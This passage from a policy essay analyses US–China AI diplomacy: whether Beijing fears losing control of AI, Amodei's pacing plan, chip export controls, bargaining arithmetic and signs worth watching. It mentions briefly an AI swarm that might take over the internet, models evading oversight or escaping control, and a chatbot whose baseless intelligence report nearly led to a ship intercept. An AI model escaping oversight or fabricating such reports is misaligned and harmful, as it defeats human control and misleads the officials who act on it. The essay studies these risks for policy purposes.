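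Amodei wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". But he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger", because Chinese projects would run risks that American companies were carefully preventing and might let China dominate democracies militarily. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He expected these measures to widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

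The two halves of the plan are more compatible than they first appear. In *The Race to What?*, an otherwise critical reply, Bauschard (2026) explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. McGuire's figure of eight months is less than that, but Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would provide most or all of the time Amodei wants. On this reasoning, chip controls substitute for Chinese agreement, and American companies could slow down whether or not Beijing was worried.

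However, Washington can't bargain with the part of the lead that American companies use to slow down, so it would have to choose how much to use for safety and how much to keep as leverage. If the controls extended the lead to 18 months and the companies used 12 of them to slow down, the remaining 6 months would be less than the 8 that McGuire started with, and Beijing would have less to fear.

Timing is also a problem. An eight-month gap would take ten months to grow to 18 months even if all Chinese progress stopped, and 20 months if controls cut China's progress to half the American rate. If Amodei is right that a swarm could take over the internet within a year, most of the leverage would come too late.

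Bauschard also objects that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window". He cites a warning from 2025 that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the American advantage became permanent. In the bargaining example, that risk would lower Washington's no-deal value too. If the prospect of a war cut it from 30 to 10, the split would return to 50–50, and both sides would be in more danger.

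Amodei kept to his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He described the third step as coordinating with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomed the incident hotline the two governments had agreed in September.

### What Beijing's reply shows

The Global Times published a hostile editorial the day after Amodei's essay appeared. It conceded that the essay seemed to be about global safety, but called it "in essence, a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). When a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the essay on 14 September, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Stan also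 reports that the commerce ministry replied to the essay with a charge of "technological hegemony", but the ministry may have been responding to an earlier American accusation about copying AI models.

Chinese experts made more specific criticisms in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, found it contradictory to ask China to cooperate while openly trying to widen the gap with it. Xiao Qian, whose work on technical exchanges shows she takes loss of control seriously, said Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheap Chinese open-source models.

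The public record suggests that Chinese concern about AI grew while China was under pressure, which is evidence against the interpretation that pressure destroyed it. Chinese regulators published their first explicit loss-of-control scenario almost two years after the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. *Qiushi* printed its warning about human survival two months after the quarrel over Amodei's essay. Chinese concern might still have grown faster without the pressure.

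The scornful reply is only slight evidence that Beijing's concern was never strong. One could argue that a frightened government would have welcomed an American offer to slow down, but Amodei could not make that offer on Washington's behalf, and he wanted China to stay behind. Even a very worried government would probably have objected. Suppose a worried Beijing had an 85 percent chance of replying with scorn and an unworried one a 95 percent chance. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then lower the chance of a worried Beijing from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

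Americans and Europeans raised many of the same objections, which makes those objections even less informative about Beijing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's worry might be genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. In June, the technology site The Decoder had already responded to an earlier Amodei essay with *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Readers would not conclude from either article that its writer was indifferent to AI risk.

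Pressure is more likely to affect what worried Chinese officials can do. An adviser who privately favours pacing would now have to defend an idea whose best-known American advocate wants to hold China back for years, and so may keep quiet despite being as worried as before. Amodei's language may cause a similar problem in the West. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against a common threat. The letter concedes that the study was about the public, who don't negotiate agreements, but elected leaders still answer to them.

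*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) avoids part of the problem. It argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should use the threat of "throttling" Chinese AI to get a mutual deal. A threat gives Beijing a reason to comply only if complying ends the threat. McGuire keeps export controls out of the talks, and Amodei would maintain them while seeking cooperation, so neither offers Beijing relief from the controls in exchange for accepting limits.

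### Chips in exchange for safety

Washington could instead relax its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, which is close to McGuire's first option. This bargain doesn't require Beijing to fear AI, because relaxed controls would give it a reason to act as if it did. Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI development, so relaxing them would be worth a great deal to Beijing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised a question from Beijing's side: if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting access to frontier computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

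Trump has already relaxed some controls in exchange for money. Around the start of 2026, he allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent cut for the US government, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026). Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The decision weakened Washington's bargaining position, because Beijing has less reason to make safety commitments in exchange for chips if its companies can buy them.

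A serious difficulty with trading chips for safety commitments is that Chinese laboratories would use the chips to train more capable models, which would make loss of control more likely. The commitments would have to reduce the risk by more than the chips increased it. That is even harder if Sheehan is right that a government doing safety work as a grudging concession will do it badly.

The order of the exchange also matters, because Washington can't take back chips once Nvidia has delivered them, while Beijing can stop keeping its promises at any time. Washington could allow the chips to be delivered in stages and ask for something it can check before each shipment. Published safety tests would be a sensible start, since anyone can see whether a laboratory has published them, though not whether it ran them honestly.

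Another option is to rent out computing power instead of selling chips. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly already train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which Anthropic says the current controls do not cover. Washington could permit this openly where inspectors could monitor the training, and cut off any company that broke the rules. That would solve Washington's problem by making Beijing more dependent. As Lee observed, each country wants to stop the other from establishing a technological "chokepoint" over it, and renting out chips would give Washington one.

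### American worry as Chinese leverage

Beijing can also gain leverage over Washington. A Chinese negotiator who reads that the head of a leading American laboratory expects AI agents to be able to take over the internet within a year can infer that the Americans are in a hurry. If the White House shared that fear and Beijing did not, Washington would be worse off than Beijing without a deal, and Beijing could ask for chips, access to American models, or a larger say in the rules.

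The Global Times made a mild attempt at this in an editorial arguing that excluding China from global AI innovation would significantly increase the "risks of loss of control", as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported. The editorial used an American fear to argue for lifting American restrictions. In the conditions it set in August, a Chinese state television account had also asked Washington to act first.

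So far Beijing has had little success, probably because the most frightened Americans do not run the government. In September, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown. His apparent indifference is bad for safety policy, but it protects Washington's bargaining position. If he came to share the fears of the 1,000 employees who signed the open letter, a deal would be more likely, but its terms would probably be worse for the United States.

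Both governments therefore have a reason to hide their worry, which makes the premise harder to test. The security minister might have left loss of control off his list because Beijing did not want to look anxious. But a government mainly interested in leverage would probably not have let *Qiushi* warn, three days before a summit, that AI might threaten human survival. Either Beijing did not see AI risk as something to bargain over, or it thought that looking responsible mattered more than leverage.

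American advocates of pacing sometimes want to increase Chinese worry rather than exploit it. The subtitle of Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) called for making China "properly scared", so he evidently did not think it was scared enough. The best way to frighten Beijing about loss of control is to show it evidence, such as a full account of the Hugging Face attack. But a government that shares such evidence reveals its own failures and fear. Officials who see concern as leverage will want to keep those accounts secret, which would make the new incident channel of little use.

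### The steps that each version requires

The versions differ in what must replace fear of losing control. The table applies the four steps to a deal that both sides keep.

| Version | What Beijing needs | What Washington needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage from fear of AI escaping | Steps 1 and 2 before it will pay for a deal; steps 3 and 4 to deliver what it promised | Less to lose than Beijing if talks fail |
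| McGuire's maximum pressure | Steps 3 and 4; fear of American AI replaces steps 1 and 2 | Steps 3 and 4 for the constraints it offers in return |
| Amodei's pacing with chip controls | None while America slows down within its lead; all four for global pacing | All four |
| Chips for safety commitments | Steps 3 and 4; the chips replace steps 1 and 2 | Steps 1 and 2, since it gives up part of its lead |
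| American worry as Chinese leverage | Steps 3 and 4, if it promises limits in return | Steps 1 and 2 |

Of the possible sources of US leverage over Beijing, only fear of AI escaping human control depends on Beijing being more worried about loss of control than Washington. China could use that fear as leverage over Washington only if Washington were the more worried of the two.

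## What happens to each proposal if the premise is false or out of date

Only one of the five proposals, the attempt to use Chinese fear as leverage, depends on Beijing being more worried than Washington. The other four depend on Beijing being worried enough to take the steps they involve. The table shows what each proposal relies on and what would follow if Beijing's concern fell short.

| Proposal | Steps it needs from Beijing | Kind of concern it needs | What is lost if that concern is missing | How soon the failure would show | Whether Washington could reverse it |
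|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exchanges | Step 1; none for one-sided publication | Sufficient concern | Staff time and perhaps some useful methods | After a few meetings | Yes, except for knowledge already shared |
| Talks on pacing | Step 1 and a conditional step 2; all four for an actual slowdown | Sufficient concern | Time; in a slowdown, part of the American lead | Within months for talks, perhaps a year for a slowdown | Talks easily; a lost lead slowly, if at all |
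| Joint red lines | None to declare; all four to enforce | Sufficient concern | Safety, if people trust a line that nobody enforces | At the first known crossing, which could take years | Yes, at some diplomatic cost |
| Treaty to halt superintelligence | All four | Sufficient concern in both countries | Negotiating effort; after signing, possibly years of lead | During negotiations, unless China signs intending to cheat | Only with 12 months' notice and the loss of large chip clusters |
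| Leverage from Chinese fear | Steps 1 and 2 to make Beijing pay; 3 and 4 to deliver | More concern than Washington has | The expected concessions and some goodwill | When Washington names its price | The demand, yes; the suspicion it caused, less easily |

The more damaging failures would mostly take longer to notice. Everyone would see after two or three meetings that an exchange was unproductive, while an American slowdown could run for a year before anyone knew whether China was matching it. Red lines are an exception, because an insincere declaration would do almost no damage but could go undetected for decades.

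### A rule for acting on an uncertain belief

A policymaker who is unsure about Beijing can still compare a proposal's possible gain with its possible loss. Let *p* be the probability that the premise holds in the form the proposal needs, *G* the gain if it does, and *L* the loss if it doesn't. The proposal's expected value is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*).

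Suppose talks would gain 20 units if Beijing is worried and lose 1 if it isn't. They are worthwhile if the chance that Beijing is worried is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. Now suppose America slows down before any deal, hoping that China will follow, and that this would gain 60 units if China follows and lose ground worth 30 if it doesn't. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the chance that China follows is above 30/90, or about 33 percent.

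The same view of China gives a different *p* for each proposal, because talks need only the first of the four steps and the slowdown needs all of them. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have held, *p* is 80 percent for talks and 41 percent for the slowdown, and both pass. At 75 percent a step, the slowdown's *p* drops to 32 percent and it fails. Nobody can judge Chinese politics to within five percentage points, so the rule gives a firm answer on talks but hardly any on the slowdown.

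The rule treats each choice as final, so it leaves out the value of what Washington could learn from talks. The former officials Chow interviewed wanted talks partly for this reason. Suppose *p* for the slowdown is 30 percent. Slowing down at once is worth 18 − 21, or −3, so Washington shouldn't do it. If talks always revealed whether China would follow, Washington could hold them first and slow down only when China would. That plan would be worth 17, after subtracting 1 for the talks. If the talks gave the right answer four times in five, it would still be worth about 9. But if Beijing can act the same way in talks whatever it believes, Washington learns nothing and still loses the 1.

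The calculation also leaves out harm to later bargaining. A government that pleads for talks shows that it is anxious. If this set Washington back by 4 in a later negotiation, the loss from failed talks would rise from 1 to 5, and the threshold from 5 percent to 20 percent. Slowing down before a deal would weaken Washington's bargaining position more, because it can't trade restraint it has already given away.

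Being able to change course lowers the threshold. If American intelligence could establish within a few months that China was not slowing down, and American companies then returned to full speed, the loss from the slowdown might be 10 instead of 30. The threshold for *p* would then be only 14 percent.

### Four different failures

Beijing may never have been worried. Its documents on loss of control would then be an attempt to gain standing, or to draw Americans into talks where it could bring up chips. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, an exchange among China specialists in June 2026, reports critics' view that Beijing will use talks as "performative cover" for objecting to export controls, and grants that they may be right. If they are, Beijing's fear could not be used as leverage, and talks on a treaty would fail in the first session.

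Outreach would lose much less. Chinese developers could still use public American safety research, and both governments would still want to keep biological weapons away from terrorists. The same contributor suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, which requires no fear of runaway AI. If Beijing were unworried, Americans could also use the exchanges to try to persuade it to take the risk seriously.

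A second possibility, which fits the public record better, is that Beijing is worried but puts catching up first. This is the worst case for the US slowing down before a deal, because Chinese leaders could sincerely regret the danger and still use the time to catch up. Technical exchanges would do well, because officials who believe in a danger but refuse to slow down have good reason to want safety methods that don't slow them down. Red lines that don't require giving up useful capabilities would survive, and so would an agreement on what should count as an emergency. A treaty would have to wait until Beijing's priorities changed, which might happen once China had caught up or after a disaster.

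Beijing may instead fear only American AI. Another ChinaFile contributor writes that Chinese cybersecurity firms admit they have nothing comparable to Anthropic's Mythos. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, responded that the winners would be those who used AI agents and computing power to lead in building new offensive and defensive systems. A fear like his leads to more Chinese AI development.

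Beijing also has reason to fear American mistakes. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells a CNN story about an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command. In spring 2026 the analyst's AI chatbot produced a report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft were already in the air to intercept the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

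A government with that fear would want an incident channel, but mainly to receive American reports. In talks on the pace of AI development, it would first ask America to slow down alone, though it might settle for a joint slowdown. Washington would have some leverage, since it could offer restraint that Beijing wanted, but doing so would mean limiting its own developers.

The premise also fails if Washington has become as worried as Beijing, which would be partly good news. In the earlier bargaining example, equal fear removed Washington's leverage, but each side gained 40 from a deal instead of 30. American delegates at a technical exchange would also have political support at home, and a Chinese adviser could no longer dismiss pacing as something Washington doesn't believe in.

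Washington has become more worried about AI, but it isn't clear that it now worries about loss of control as much as Beijing does. According to ChinaFile, Mythos prompted members of the Trump administration to voice concern, and an executive order then set up a voluntary 30-day review before release. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the September talks with Trump's public rejection of such limits. The administration's concern is also mostly about hacking rather than loss of control.

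That difference affects whether American worry helps outreach. Somebody who fears that any powerful model may escape wants the other side's models to be safe too, while somebody who fears Chinese hackers wants a bigger American lead. Bessent is in the second group. He told CNBC after Shenzhen that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported.

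### The pressure strategy under the same test

McGuire already doubts that Beijing cares about safety, so his plan to tighten chip controls until Beijing negotiates doesn't rely on that concern. The plan would backfire, however, if Chinese concern is real and pressure turns it into suspicion. Suppose pressure yields a gain of 30 if it works as he expects and a loss of 40 if it backfires. By the same rule, Washington should apply it only if the chance of backfiring is below 30/70, or about 43 percent.

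The bad outcome happens only if Beijing's concern is real and pressure would spoil it. If the chance of the first is 70 percent and the chance that pressure would then spoil the concern is 50 percent, the combined chance is 35 percent and pressure passes. Raising the second figure to 70 percent brings the combined chance to 49 percent, and pressure fails.

Two rounds of American calls for a slowdown offer some evidence on that second figure. When Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and the 1,000 employees called for one in June and July, mainstream Chinese media gave them some coverage but the government made no official statement, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. Amodei's September essay, which tied a slowdown to tighter chip controls, drew official attacks within days.

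The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay also appeared less than two weeks before a summit and attracted more attention everywhere. Still, it suggests officials were angrier about the chip controls than about the slowdown. The later *Qiushi* warning suggests that pressure doesn't remove all concern, but pressure may still make officials less willing to act with Americans.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a greater danger, that American efforts to win a race to superintelligence could provoke one, since China does not yet appear bent on racing. A race would create three risks: that the rival finishes first, that war breaks out, and that nobody controls the result. If they are right, pressure could be a mistake even if China is unworried about losing control of AI, because a country can stay out of a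 race for reasons other than fear. Their description of China was less certain by the end of 2026, when Chinese laboratories were talking openly about models that train themselves.

### A package meant to hold up either way

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, responded to the employees' letter with 23 recommendations that it considers worthwhile even if the danger never arrives. It does not call for a slowdown now. It wants the government to set thresholds in advance for AI that does AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and chips from its riskiest research to safety work, or to wider use of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, give five tests for each measure:

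1. It targets only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. It doesn't systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.
5. It doesn't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

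The third test protects against being wrong about AI, but a policymaker who also wants protection against being wrong about Beijing has to sort the recommendations again.

Fourteen of the proposals require nothing from China. They include disclosure by AI companies, at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, guidelines for a sudden jump in AI capability, and better defences against hacking and disease. Verification research also belongs in this group. Better verification removes an obstacle to a deal if Beijing is worried, and if it isn't, American companies could still use the same tools to hold one another to shared limits. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on verification, so even a small programme could make a difference.

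Another seven recommendations would extend the American lead to gain time and leverage. The Institute for Progress estimates that America has about a tenfold advantage in computing power and a lead of about eight months. It thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools could raise the computing advantage to well over a hundredfold, which would add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs might add about seven more months, by an American industry estimate. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years.

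Four of those seven concern electricity, data centres, the security of American models and records of chip sales. They build up or protect the American industry, though officials could use the sales records to enforce restrictions. The other three restrict China directly, by cutting its access to chipmaking tools, chips and the outputs of American models.

Those three recommendations are hard to reconcile with the fourth test. If Beijing is more cautious than Washington, holding China back disadvantages the more cautious country. The Institute could answer that caution should be judged by what laboratories do, whatever their leaders fear, and that few Chinese laboratories publish safety tests. That is reasonable, but it makes the three recommendations depend on a judgement about China.

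The last two recommendations keep diplomacy open. Washington would use its dialogue with Beijing to draft shared guidelines on automated AI research and to discuss which verification tools each side might accept. Countries with national AI institutes would do similar work together. The Institute expects any lead to run out because efficiency in training AI may be improving at least tenfold a year. Chinese developers would then face the same dangers as American ones. In theory, then, keeping a lead is compatible with diplomacy, since the lead gives Washington time and diplomacy prepares it for the lead's end.

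Events in November partly tested them. On the 16th, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department acted on one of the gaps the Institute had identified, Chinese use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Its new rule requires licences to ship such chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The article also quotes China's Foreign Ministry complaining that the rule ran counter to understandings between the two sides. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

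Xi met Trump anyway and asked for closer coordination on AI safety. Huxiu pointed out that Chinese officials had also come to the September talks less than two weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. So far, Beijing has evidently been willing to talk under pressure.

Beijing would find it harder to accept an agreement that requires openness, even if it badly wanted a deal on loss of control. Verification would normally begin with each government declaring its chips. Smugglers brought many of China's chips into the country, and a Chinese list of them would help American officials enforce export controls, so Beijing would have good reason to keep it secret. An amnesty for declared chips would help, but it would be hard to combine with the Institute's call for a crackdown on smuggling.

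Restrictions on chips may also be harder to reverse than they look, because lifting them does not undo the Chinese industry they encouraged. Washington now licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese buyers had placed few orders because they were trying to build their own supply. He thought they were probably many years behind.

Of the 23 recommendations, 20 are fairly sound whether or not Beijing is worried, but the other three depend on whether it is. A government unsure of its reading of China could adopt the 20 at once and use the talks to help it decide on the rest. The drawback is that more chips would reach China while it waited.

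### Signs that should change a policymaker's mind

A sign is useful if it is much more likely under one account of Beijing than under another. A policymaker would learn very little from another speech by Xi on human control, because he would give it whether his government was worried or only wanted to look responsible. Suppose someone puts the chance that China would match an American slowdown at 30 percent, just under the threshold. If they then see a sign that is three times as likely if China would match the slowdown than if it wouldn't, they should raise their estimate to 56 percent.

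Binding limits on Chinese laboratories would be the best evidence that Beijing had taken the third step. ChinaFile describes three draft AI laws by Chinese legal scholars. One, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require providers of AI agents to let users revoke an agent's permissions and shut it down. It would also penalise companies that retaliate against staff who report safety concerns. Scholars' drafts can influence legislation, as one on privacy did between 2019 and 2021.

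The content of any new law would matter more than its passage, since rules on copyright or layoffs would not show that Beijing fears loss of control. If a regulator held back a leading Chinese model because the model had evaded oversight, that would be hard to explain without such a fear. A smaller sign would be a Chinese delegation willing to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Gilad Abiri proposed this as the next subject for the dialogue in the Chinese business outlet Caixin in November.

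It is easier to observe whether delegations include technical staff. The September exchange took place inside economic and trade consultations, and Huxiu describes eight hours of closed talks in New York between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. If Beijing starts sending model testers, and sends the same ones again, it probably wants to learn something from the talks. Diplomats who return to export controls at every session are probably there to seek access to chips.

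Use of the incident channel could be the most revealing sign. In September, Huxiu noted that no Chinese body had clearly taken charge of it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) called for the two governments to make a habit of talking before an emergency, so regular test calls would be a good start. Yuyuan Tantian argued that without reports nobody can build a record of cases or learn how the risk is changing. If Beijing agrees, it should report Chinese incidents too.

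If Beijing warned of an escaped Chinese model that Americans would never have discovered, that would be strong evidence that it keeps its commitments. If it used the channel only to ask about American models, it would seem to fear only American AI. Silence would be ambiguous at first. According to Huxiu, the British organisation CLTR counted 306 cases of AI slipping out of control in July 2026 alone. Most were presumably minor, but a year without a single report would most likely mean that neither government wanted to use the channel.

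A few other events should also change people's estimates:

- Beijing suspends talks on AI safety in retaliation for a chip rule or a quarrel over Taiwan. This would suggest that it regards the talks as a favour to Washington.
- A leading Chinese laboratory delays a model over loss of control and publishes the test results that worried it.
- Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, a bill of July 2026 that would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This would be evidence that American concern is growing and that any American leverage is shrinking.
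- Washington offers Beijing a specific, verifiable limit that binds both countries. It has not publicly done so, and Beijing's reply would be better evidence than anything either government has published.
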